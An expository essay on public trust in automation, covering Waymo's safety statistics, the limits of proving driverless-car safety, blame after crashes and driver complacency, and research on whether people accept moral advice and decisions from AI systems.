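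The benchmark comes from police reports of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same areas, on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because US officials estimate that about 32% of them are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the rates for the other two types of crash, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

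The company has an interest in the result, but it works from crash reports that federal rules require, and it publishes a list so that other researchers can repeat the analysis. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and includes a collaboration with the reinsurer Swiss Re. It also reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. We can't assume that they would do as well on an unfamiliar country road. The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

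The count of serious crashes could also be slightly too low. Waymo relies on police reports to classify crashes, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. If three of these turned out to be serious, the reduction would be about 90% instead of 95%.

The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404, and in 88 rear-end injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. In some of the rear-end crashes, another driver presumably ran into the back of a Waymo, which its software can do little to prevent.

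Waymo's results have stayed fairly stable as its service has grown. After its cars had driven 56.7 million miles, the company reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and the figure is now 93%.

If these figures are right, Waymo's cars are more than five times as safe as the average driver for injuries of any kind, and nearly twenty times as safe for serious ones. That is more than respondents in Liu and colleagues' surveys asked for. It would also be enough for the careful drivers in the earlier example, because a car with 82% fewer crashes than average would have 0.32 crashes over the period, about a third as many as those drivers have.

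### Why nobody can see the difference

In the United States, about 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. In a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe. If a fleet kills people at a rate of *r* per mile and drives *m* miles, the chance that it kills nobody is:

chance of no deaths = e^(−*rm*)

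A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving about 275 million miles without a death, because we would expect three deaths over that distance. If a fleet drives that far without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than the human one.

Waymo's cars have nearly covered that distance, but the calculation applies only if nobody died. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so one or more of its three serious crashes may have been fatal. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets.

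Confirming a small improvement takes even more driving. If a fleet caused 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, it would have to drive more than 30 billion miles before the difference could be clearly distinguished from chance. Shariff and colleagues point out that companies can't collect that much data with test vehicles, so the public would have to accept the cars before anyone knew exactly how safe they were.

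No passenger can judge this from experience. Waymo (2026) describes 220 million miles as more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so 275 million miles is more than 300 lifetimes. Injuries are far more common than deaths, but still too rare for one person to compare human and automated drivers. For someone who travels 1,000 miles a year by taxi for ten years, the rates in the table imply that the chance of never being in an injury crash is about 96% with average human drivers and 99% with Waymo.

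Unlike many participants in the earlier experiments, people choosing a taxi don't see a full record of each driver's results. They have to rely on published statistics, other people's opinions and the news. The news is a poor guide because it covers crashes but not safe journeys. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2018, but Shariff and colleagues note that no other death received nearly as much attention as that of the pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars. Someone who follows the news therefore sees a machine's errors but few of its successes.

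That crash may have made people more afraid of self-driving cars. In polls by the American Automobile Association, the share of Americans who said they would be too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after the crash. In a 2017 Pew poll of people who didn't want to ride in one, 42% gave lack of trust as a reason and 30% gave safety, but only 9% gave enjoyment of driving. These polls are more than eight years old, and few of the people who answered them could have ridden in a driverless car.

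Shariff and colleagues mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly became comfortable once in the car. People who already trust driverless taxis are more likely to take one, so finding more trust among riders than non-riders wouldn't show that riding builds trust. A researcher could test whether it does by offering free rides to a random half of volunteers and later surveying all of them.

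People may also react more strongly to harm from something meant to protect them, a tendency called *betrayal aversion*. In experiments by Koehler and Gershoff, people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator. They also preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted almost twice the total risk to avoid that 0.01% chance. Shariff and colleagues suspect that companies invite the same reaction when they advertise self-driving cars mainly as a way to save lives. This is an inference from other products, but it would help explain why a few deaths could outweigh a good safety record.

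### Blame after a crash

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found no tendency to blame a machine more than a human for the same mistake when the two shared the driving of a car. Such a tendency might be expected if people hold machines to a higher standard than humans. In five studies, participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a backup driver whose job was to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100, and in some studies also how far each had caused the death.

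In one type of story, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants put most of the blame on the backup, which received about 60 points more than the main driver in the first two studies. The blame did not differ reliably between human and machine backups. This counts against extending the perfect automation schema to blame, since people who believe that machines hardly ever err should find a machine's error less excusable.

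In the other type of story, the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both were at fault. Here participants blamed the human more than the machine, but the size of the difference varied greatly between studies.

| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 (a choice between one death and five) | 389 | 3.6 |
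| 4 (stories presented as news articles) | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 (as Study 4, national US sample) | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The difference arose because the machine received less blame when it had a human partner. In the second study, participants gave the machine 75.6 points when it drove alone, 59.5 when it was the main driver with a human backup and 48.5 when it was the backup to a human. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may find a person's voluntary act a better explanation for a death than a physical cause, though it isn't clear whether people regard a car's software as a physical cause, an agent or something in between.

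Awad and colleagues worry that juries would let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that governments set safety standards for shared-control cars. They point out that before the 1960s, American courts blamed drivers for crashes and put little pressure on manufacturers to protect occupants. But a gap of 2.6 points in the study that best represents the American public is weak evidence that juries would be biased. Jurors would also hear far more about a crash than these participants did.

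Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Liu, Du and Xu, which found that people judge a crash involving a self-driving car more severe and less acceptable than an equivalent crash involving an ordinary car. This is compatible with the finding of Awad and colleagues, because they compared two drivers in the same car, while Liu, Du and Xu compared crashes in two kinds of car. Someone can be more disturbed by a crash because a machine was involved and still think that the human driver should have paid attention.

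A driverless taxi has no human driver to share the blame, so the company can expect to get most of it. The maker of a partly automated car may get less, even if its software made the same mistake.

The label companies give the technology may matter little. Dorsch and Deroy, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before they read about incidents involving AI in cars. The label changed neither how much they blamed the AI (3.50 and 3.52) nor how confident they would feel using it. But people who read the "trustworthy" guidelines were more likely to agree that such systems care about our well-being.

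### Drivers who stop watching the road

Partly automated cars can fail because their drivers trust them too much. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot do most of the driving but require the driver to watch constantly and be ready to take over. This job resembles the one in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's simulator, where people who monitored an automated routine while doing other tasks missed many of the routine's failures.

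In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a tractor-trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. Awad and colleagues describe it as the first deadly crash of its kind. Tesla said neither Autopilot nor the driver detected the trailer's white side against a bright sky, so neither braked. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, investigated and did not find Tesla at fault. Reports spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this.

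The human backup failed in this crash, but it isn't clear that complacency was the reason. The driver may have looked away because he trusted the car, or he may have been looking ahead and missed a white trailer against a bright sky, which the car also failed to detect. A human backup is least useful in conditions that cause the person and the machine to make the same mistake.

The Uber car that crashed in March 2018 also had a backup driver. A few seconds before it hit a pedestrian, its software determined that braking was needed, but the car did not brake, and the driver braked too late. A prosecutor cleared Uber of criminal liability, while press reports focused on the driver's distraction. This matches the experiments by Awad and colleagues, in which people blamed the human more when both the human and the car had failed.

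Crash reports can't show how common this kind of inattention is, because they leave out everyone who looks away and gets home safely. But we can see why careful drivers might gradually stop watching. Suppose a partly automated car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. If every mistake led to an injury crash when nobody stepped in, the car would have 100 such crashes per million miles without supervision, more than 25 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. But an owner who drives 1,000 miles a month has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake in a given month and a 30% chance of seeing none in a year, and might conclude from a faultless year that the car can drive itself.

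Checking a reliable machine only now and then can be sensible if there is time to correct a fault, but on the road there often isn't. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels 440 feet during a five-second glance at a phone. If the car can fail to detect an obstacle and give no warning, its driver has to watch the road nearly all the time, so the automation saves much less effort than it seems to.

Warning drivers to stay alert may do little to solve this. A similar instruction made no significant difference in Skitka's simulated flights, where checking took only a glance. Drivers have to watch for hours, usually with nothing to correct.

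## Accepting a machine's moral judgement

Researchers can compare human and automated drivers by counting crashes, because almost everyone agrees that crashes are bad. They have no similar way to count moral mistakes. This is one reason to expect that people will resist a machine's judgement even more on moral questions than they do when it makes forecasts or looks for soldiers. The argument has three premises:

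- People often refuse to rely on a machine even when its results show that it is better than they are.
- Moral questions have no agreed score, so no results could show that a machine answers them better.
- People believe that a moral judge must be able to think and feel, and that machines can't do both.

If all three are true, the conclusion is plausible. But "accepting" a machine's moral judgement could mean letting the machine decide, wanting its advice, or changing one's mind after reading that advice, and people respond differently in each case. Experiments alone can't establish whether people should defer to a machine on moral matters.

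### Questions without an agreed score

People reject better machine judgements only under certain conditions. In the forecasting experiments, people mostly preferred the algorithm until they saw it make errors. They also resisted it less when the alternative was a stranger's judgement rather than their own.

The lack of a score on moral questions could therefore make people less willing to accept a machine's judgement, because they can't see a good record, or more willing, because they never see it get an answer wrong. They can see only whether it agrees with them, and those who are sure of their own moral views will take any disagreement as the machine's mistake.

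*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early attempt to get around this problem, a program called MedEthEx that was meant to give doctors ethical advice in cases such as a patient refusing treatment. A medical ethicist trained it by rating how strongly each response engaged four duties (respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just) and saying which response was right. The program looked for a rule that reproduced those verdicts. It couldn't learn from two trainers who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one ethicist would say. Since medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks, copying one of them accurately doesn't show that a program is right.

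However, many moral decisions also involve questions of fact, which do have a score. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, asked participants about Jason, a child with a spinal injury who will probably be paralysed for life. A new operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Suppose, to keep the sum simple, that Jason will certainly be paralysed without the operation, and that the operation will either cure him or kill him. Operating is then the better choice if:

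5% × badness of death < badness of paralysis

In other words, the surgeon should operate unless death is more than 20 times as bad as paralysis. Doctors can check the 5% against the results of earlier operations, but no record can show how much worse death is than paralysis. A person could sensibly rely on a machine for the 5% and still want a human to weigh death against paralysis.

### Letting a machine decide

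Bigman and Gray ran nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In most of them, each participant read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated statements such as "It is appropriate" for that human or machine to make the decision. The average rating is a permissibility score from 1 to 5. The table shows the main results, with *d* calculated from the averages and standard deviations. The fifth study had about 460 participants, and the others had about 210 to 240 each.

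| Study | Decision | Human | Machine | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | −1.60 |
| 2 | Whether to grant parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | −1.61 |
| 3 | Jason's surgery, which kills him | 2.81 | 1.91 | −0.79 |
| 4 | A drone strike that kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | −1.17 |
| 4 (repeated) | The same, with no mention of compassion | 2.77 | 1.65 | −1.03 |
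| 5 | A drone strike that fails or succeeds | 3.53 | 1.90 | −1.50 |
| 6 | Jason's surgery, which cures him | 3.43 | 2.71 | −0.62 |

Some of the descriptions favoured the human. In the parole study, the machine was a supercomputer used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making", and the alternative was a committee of legal and mental health experts and members of the community. Participants also read that parole depends partly on a prisoner's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims. In the third and fourth studies, the text described the human as highly compassionate and the machine as having no compassion. But when Bigman and Gray removed that contrast from the drone story, the gap barely shrank.

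Participants may have expected the machine to make worse decisions, so Bigman and Gray told some of them how the decision had turned out. In the fifth study, half read that the missile killed a terrorist and caused only minor injuries to a few civilians, and half read that it missed him and killed four children on their way to school. The good outcome raised the ratings of both the human and the machine, and the gap between them did not change significantly. Participants also preferred the human when Jason made a full recovery.

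Participants could reasonably have thought the machine was lucky, though, since a single good result is weak evidence that a decider is reliable. In the ninth study, Bigman and Gray therefore gave success rates when they asked 201 people whether a doctor or a computer should decide about Jason's surgery. Only 7% chose the computer when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% chose it when its rate was 95%.

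This result counts against the premise that people reject machines even when the machines have proved better. Most people switched once they saw a clear advantage, whereas 81% of the students in the soldier-detection experiment kept their own answers. It probably matters that the people choosing for Jason had no judgement of their own to give up, and that they read a summary of the computer's record instead of seeing each failure. The description also defined a successful decision as one with a positive outcome, a way of scoring decisions that moral questions usually lack.

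The computer's higher success rate mattered much less when participants judged only one decision-maker. In a version with 409 people, everyone learned that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. Participants did not rate letting a decision-maker with a 95% success rate decide as significantly more permissible than letting one with a 75% rate do so. A doctor with the average success rate scored slightly higher than the more successful computer (2.94 against 2.63), though this difference could be due to chance (p = .067).

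People are much more willing to let a machine advise than decide. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 participants who should decide Jason's case, 64 chose the doctor with the computer's advice, 32 chose the doctor alone and 4 chose the computer alone.

None of this shows that people resist machines *more* on moral questions, because Bigman and Gray, as they acknowledge, included no non-moral decisions for comparison. The gaps in the table are several times the average of −0.21 in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis, but the studies it covers measured many other kinds of response. A direct test would keep the machine, the patient and the stakes the same, and ask some participants who should estimate the risk that surgery kills Jason and others who should decide whether that risk is worth taking.

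### The ability to think and feel

Bigman and Gray explain the aversion by how people perceive minds. Earlier research by Gray and others suggests that people judge a mind on two dimensions. *Agency* is the capacity to think, plan and carry out intentions, and *experience* is the capacity to feel things such as pain, fear and compassion. Participants in the parole study thought the computer could reason to some degree but could feel almost nothing. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave it 2.73 for agency and 1.20 for experience, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the committee.

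To see whether these perceptions explain the gap in permissibility, Bigman and Gray used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one difference goes along with another. In the parole study, agency ratings accounted for about half of the gap and experience ratings for about a tenth. For the failed drone strike, agency accounted for about a sixth and experience for about two thirds. In the study where Jason recovered, only agency made a significant contribution. People seem to connect moral judgement with having a mind, but it isn't clear whether they care more about thinking or feeling.

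The analysis is also weak evidence about causes. Nearly everyone gave the machine the lowest possible rating for experience, so the ratings barely help distinguish objections to its lack of feelings from objections to its being a machine. Participants also rated each decider's mind and the permissibility of its deciding in one sitting, and someone who disliked the idea of a machine deciding may have given it low marks for everything.

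An experiment that changes how much a machine seems to feel avoids this problem. In the eighth study, 240 participants heard a recording of the computer, which either spoke in a flat voice and said it had no emotions or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version raised the computer's experience rating from 1.14 to 1.95, but its permissibility rating rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which was not significant. Bigman and Gray suggest that a machine that seems to feel may also be unsettling, which could cancel out the benefit. The difference in experience may also have been too small to matter, since even the expressive computer seemed to feel very little.

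Changing the description of a human worked better. In a further study, about 470 people rated an officer ordering a drone strike higher for permissibility when the text described him as good at thinking (3.27 against 2.71) or able to feel (3.24 against 2.76). So people do want a moral decision maker to have both abilities. But the officer who felt little still scored well above the computer in the fifth study, which averaged 1.90 in a similar story. People may therefore object to something about machines besides their lack of feeling, although this compares two separate experiments.

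People don't seem to distrust machines in general for lacking a mind. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 468 results from 146 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. People thought the artificial partners had less agency and responsibility, but on average relied on them about as much as on humans. This is compatible with the premise about thinking and feeling, because people could believe that a machine needs a mind to decide a moral question but not to be a useful partner in a task.

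### Before and after reading the advice

Participants in the 2018 studies read about a machine's decision but not its reasons. A language model can explain its answer, and people often rate these explanations highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 US adults to rate answers to ten moral questions without saying who had written them. Participants rated GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, trustworthy and intelligent than those written by people. When later asked to pick out the computer's answers, they did better than chance.

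The human writers were university students, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could match an expert. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the high ratings to the style of the answers.

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus urged caution about such results because the column's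 questions are so difficult. Some of the columns may also have been in GPT-4o's training data.

The raters in these studies didn't know which advice came from a machine. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) examined what happens when people do know. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after the release of GPT-4, and gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to his style. In a pilot study that hid the source, people preferred the model's advice in 57% of their choices. The share was 59.6% among ordinary participants, 55.5% among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, and 51.3% among business students, though only the first differs significantly from an even split.

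The main experiment divided 642 people into three groups:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring the human |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 72.6% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 53.2% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 46.3% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion falls once they have seen how good the advice is. That is probably true, but the groups also answered different questions. People who saw only the dilemma said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which of two texts was more useful. Someone could find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to discuss a painful family conflict with a person. The two groups that read the texts answered the same question about the same texts, so comparing them measures the effect of the label more cleanly. Knowing the source raised the share who chose the human's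 text by only about 7 points.

*A moral Turing test* (2026) also found that people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. However, agreeing with a justification may also make people more likely to believe that a human wrote it.

High ratings for a machine's advice don't show that the advice is right, because the raters have no agreed way to score it either. They do show that people can prefer what a machine writes about a moral question. But when Bigman and Gray offered 100 people a choice between a computer, a doctor, and a doctor advised by the computer, only 4 wanted the computer to decide. Aharoni, Dillion and Meincke and their colleagues all used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which newer systems have since replaced, so people's opinions of current systems may differ.

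### Advisers who put total benefit first

Trust in a moral adviser also depends on what the adviser recommends. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right action is the one with the greatest total benefit, which can mean harming one person to save several. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) tested whether people trust human and AI advisers who reason this way.

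In their first study, 1,008 British participants each saw two advisers, both human or both AI. One recommended sacrificing a person for the greater good, and the other, facing a different dilemma, rejected such a sacrifice because killing is wrong. In some dilemmas the death was the means of saving others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In others it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

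Participants trusted AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. The gap, calculated from the published test statistics, was about −0.4 in both this study and a second one with 1,030 people. That is smaller than any gap in the table of Bigman and Gray's results, which again suggests that people mind a machine's advice less than its decisions.

Participants also distrusted advisers who recommended killing someone to save others. They had more trust in advisers who agreed with them, but when Myers and Everett adjusted for participants' own opinions, advisers who rejected the sacrifice were still more trusted, even in the dilemmas where most participants favoured it.

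The second study added dilemmas in which nobody dies. For example, a woman must choose between spending a week building houses for a charity and keeping her lonely mother company after an operation. Participants again trusted the adviser who appealed to the greater good less, but in these dilemmas the difference disappeared after the same adjustment. So their distrust came mainly from disagreeing with the adviser.

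People seem to expect machines to favour the greater good. Participants were more surprised when an AI rejected it than when a human did. After adjustment for participants' own opinions, recommending that someone be killed also reduced trust in a human adviser more than in an AI. Myers and Everett connect this with a 2015 experiment in which Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a machine less than a human for sacrificing one person to save more. Similarly, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in 2016 that people want self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, except when they are in the car themselves.

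Participants still trusted an AI that rejected the sacrifice less than a human who did the same, so it is unlikely that people distrust AI advisers simply because they expect them to be utilitarian. Participants also seem to have thought that an AI was more likely than a human to give good advice by luck. Even when they agreed with an AI, they were less inclined to expect to agree with it again than they were with a human. They had no record of right and wrong answers, so they had to guess from a single case how the adviser would handle the next one.

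### Advice that changes people's answers

People can distrust an adviser and still follow its advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested this in 2023 with answers that ChatGPT had given to a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Some answers endorsed the sacrifice and others opposed it. According to Myers and Everett, participants found it more acceptable to push a man off a footbridge to save five others after reading an answer in favour. This was equally true whether the researchers attributed the answer to ChatGPT or to a human.

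If people move towards whichever answer they read, and the two answers contradict each other, one group must have moved away from the truth, even if we don't know which answer is right. This resembles automation bias, except that participants had no instrument they could check.

Because people rarely face dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. GPT-4o wrote four sentences in favour of each option. Landes and colleagues attributed the text either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

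The 189 participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the generous one). Their answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after generous advice. They considered the philosopher somewhat more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but the label did not significantly change how much the advice affected them. But the study was too small to show that the two labels were equally persuasive. The published figures give a 95% interval of roughly 11 points either side of the estimated difference, and that margin is nearly as large as the effect of the advice itself.

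The second study, with 490 participants, showed more clearly how little an adviser's reputation can matter. Participants answered a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. For half of them, Landes and colleagues instructed it to give useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it suggested holding daily interpretive dance sessions. Everyone then saw the original dilemma again, with competent advice from the same system.

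People who had received bad advice from AdviceAI rated its quality at −33.4 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38.0 among those who had received good advice. Yet both groups changed their answers by about the same amount after reading the final advice, an average of 18.5 points.

This is very different from the forecasting experiments, where seeing an algorithm's errors made people less willing to use it. The form of the advice may explain the difference. A forecast is only a number, so people have to judge it by its source's record, while a paragraph about a promise to an uncle contains reasons they can assess for themselves.

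However, the third study casts doubt on how carefully people assess those reasons. Participants received a recommendation with good reasons, absurd reasons or none. The recommendation was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. This is consistent with the earlier finding that ChatGPT's advice sways people with or without a justification. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow each piece of advice if it seems good enough.

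### Whether people should defer

To *defer* to someone is to believe something because they say so. We defer to physicists about states of matter we can't observe ourselves, and few people think this is a fault. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

The philosophical case against moral deference applies even when the adviser is reliable. Suppose an adviser who is always right tells a man to keep his promise about the laptop. If he obeys without knowing why he should, he does the right thing but doesn't understand what is wrong with breaking a promise. He couldn't explain his decision to his uncle, and he would have to ask again the next time a promise became inconvenient. Hills and Howell, among the philosophers Landes and colleagues cite, argue that such deference limits a person's moral growth. Others object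 that it is inauthentic or unvirtuous, or that people who defer contribute less to their moral community. If everyone consulted the same adviser, fewer people would be able to notice its mistakes.

Defenders of artificial moral advisers give more weight to outcomes. If a machine makes better moral decisions than people do, following it will prevent harm, and the people spared may care little about someone else's moral growth. Savulescu and Maslen suggest that an artificial adviser could reduce its user's biases, and Dietrich has considered letting machines take over moral decisions completely. On this view, the man with the laptop was right to listen to it, even though he missed something valuable by not understanding promises.

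This defence depends on knowing that the machine is reliable, so it faces the problem of the missing score again. We could test a machine on easy cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. But a machine that gets these right could still fail on the hard cases people want advice on.

People can also learn from advice without deferring completely. They can treat an adviser's opinion as one consideration among several, rely on the adviser for facts and weigh the values themselves, or look only at the adviser's reasons. Some philosophers object to moral advice from language models because the models produce likely sequences of words without regard to truth. This matters a great deal to readers who defer, but Landes and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter to readers who judge the reasons for themselves, since a good argument is good whatever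 its source.

The disagreement therefore depends partly on how people use advice. If advice with good reasons is no more persuasive than advice with none, many people are probably not weighing the reasons, and the objections to deference apply. One response is to design advisers that leave the verdict to the user. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes proposals for systems that question a user's assumptions and help them think a dilemma through. People may not want such an adviser, since asking for an answer is quicker.

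### When resistance is reasonable

If people don't agree on what counts as a better result, nobody can show that they rely on a machine too little. Bigman and Gray's ratings therefore show that people object to machines as moral judges, but not that they are wrong to object.

People may also reasonably care who makes a decision, not only what the decision is. Even if an opinion poll could predict an election perfectly, few voters would accept it as a substitute for voting. A prisoner may likewise want a parole board whose members can listen to him, explain their decision and answer for it, even if an algorithm could predict more accurately whether he will reoffend.

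Wanting a judge who can feel isn't obviously a prejudice either. The philosopher David Hume argued that moral judgement requires feeling, and anyone who agrees has a reason to doubt a judge that has none. Others may think compassion distorts judgement by favouring people who are easy to sympathise with. This is a moral disagreement, and data about accuracy can't resolve it.

Resistance is harder to defend when people agree on the goal and know which decider achieves it more often. In Bigman and Gray's ninth study, 28% of participants chose a doctor with a 75% success rate over a computer with a 95% success rate. Over 100 similar cases, that choice would lead to 25 bad outcomes instead of 5. It was disuse unless those participants doubted the figures or thought that having a human decide was worth 20 more bad outcomes.
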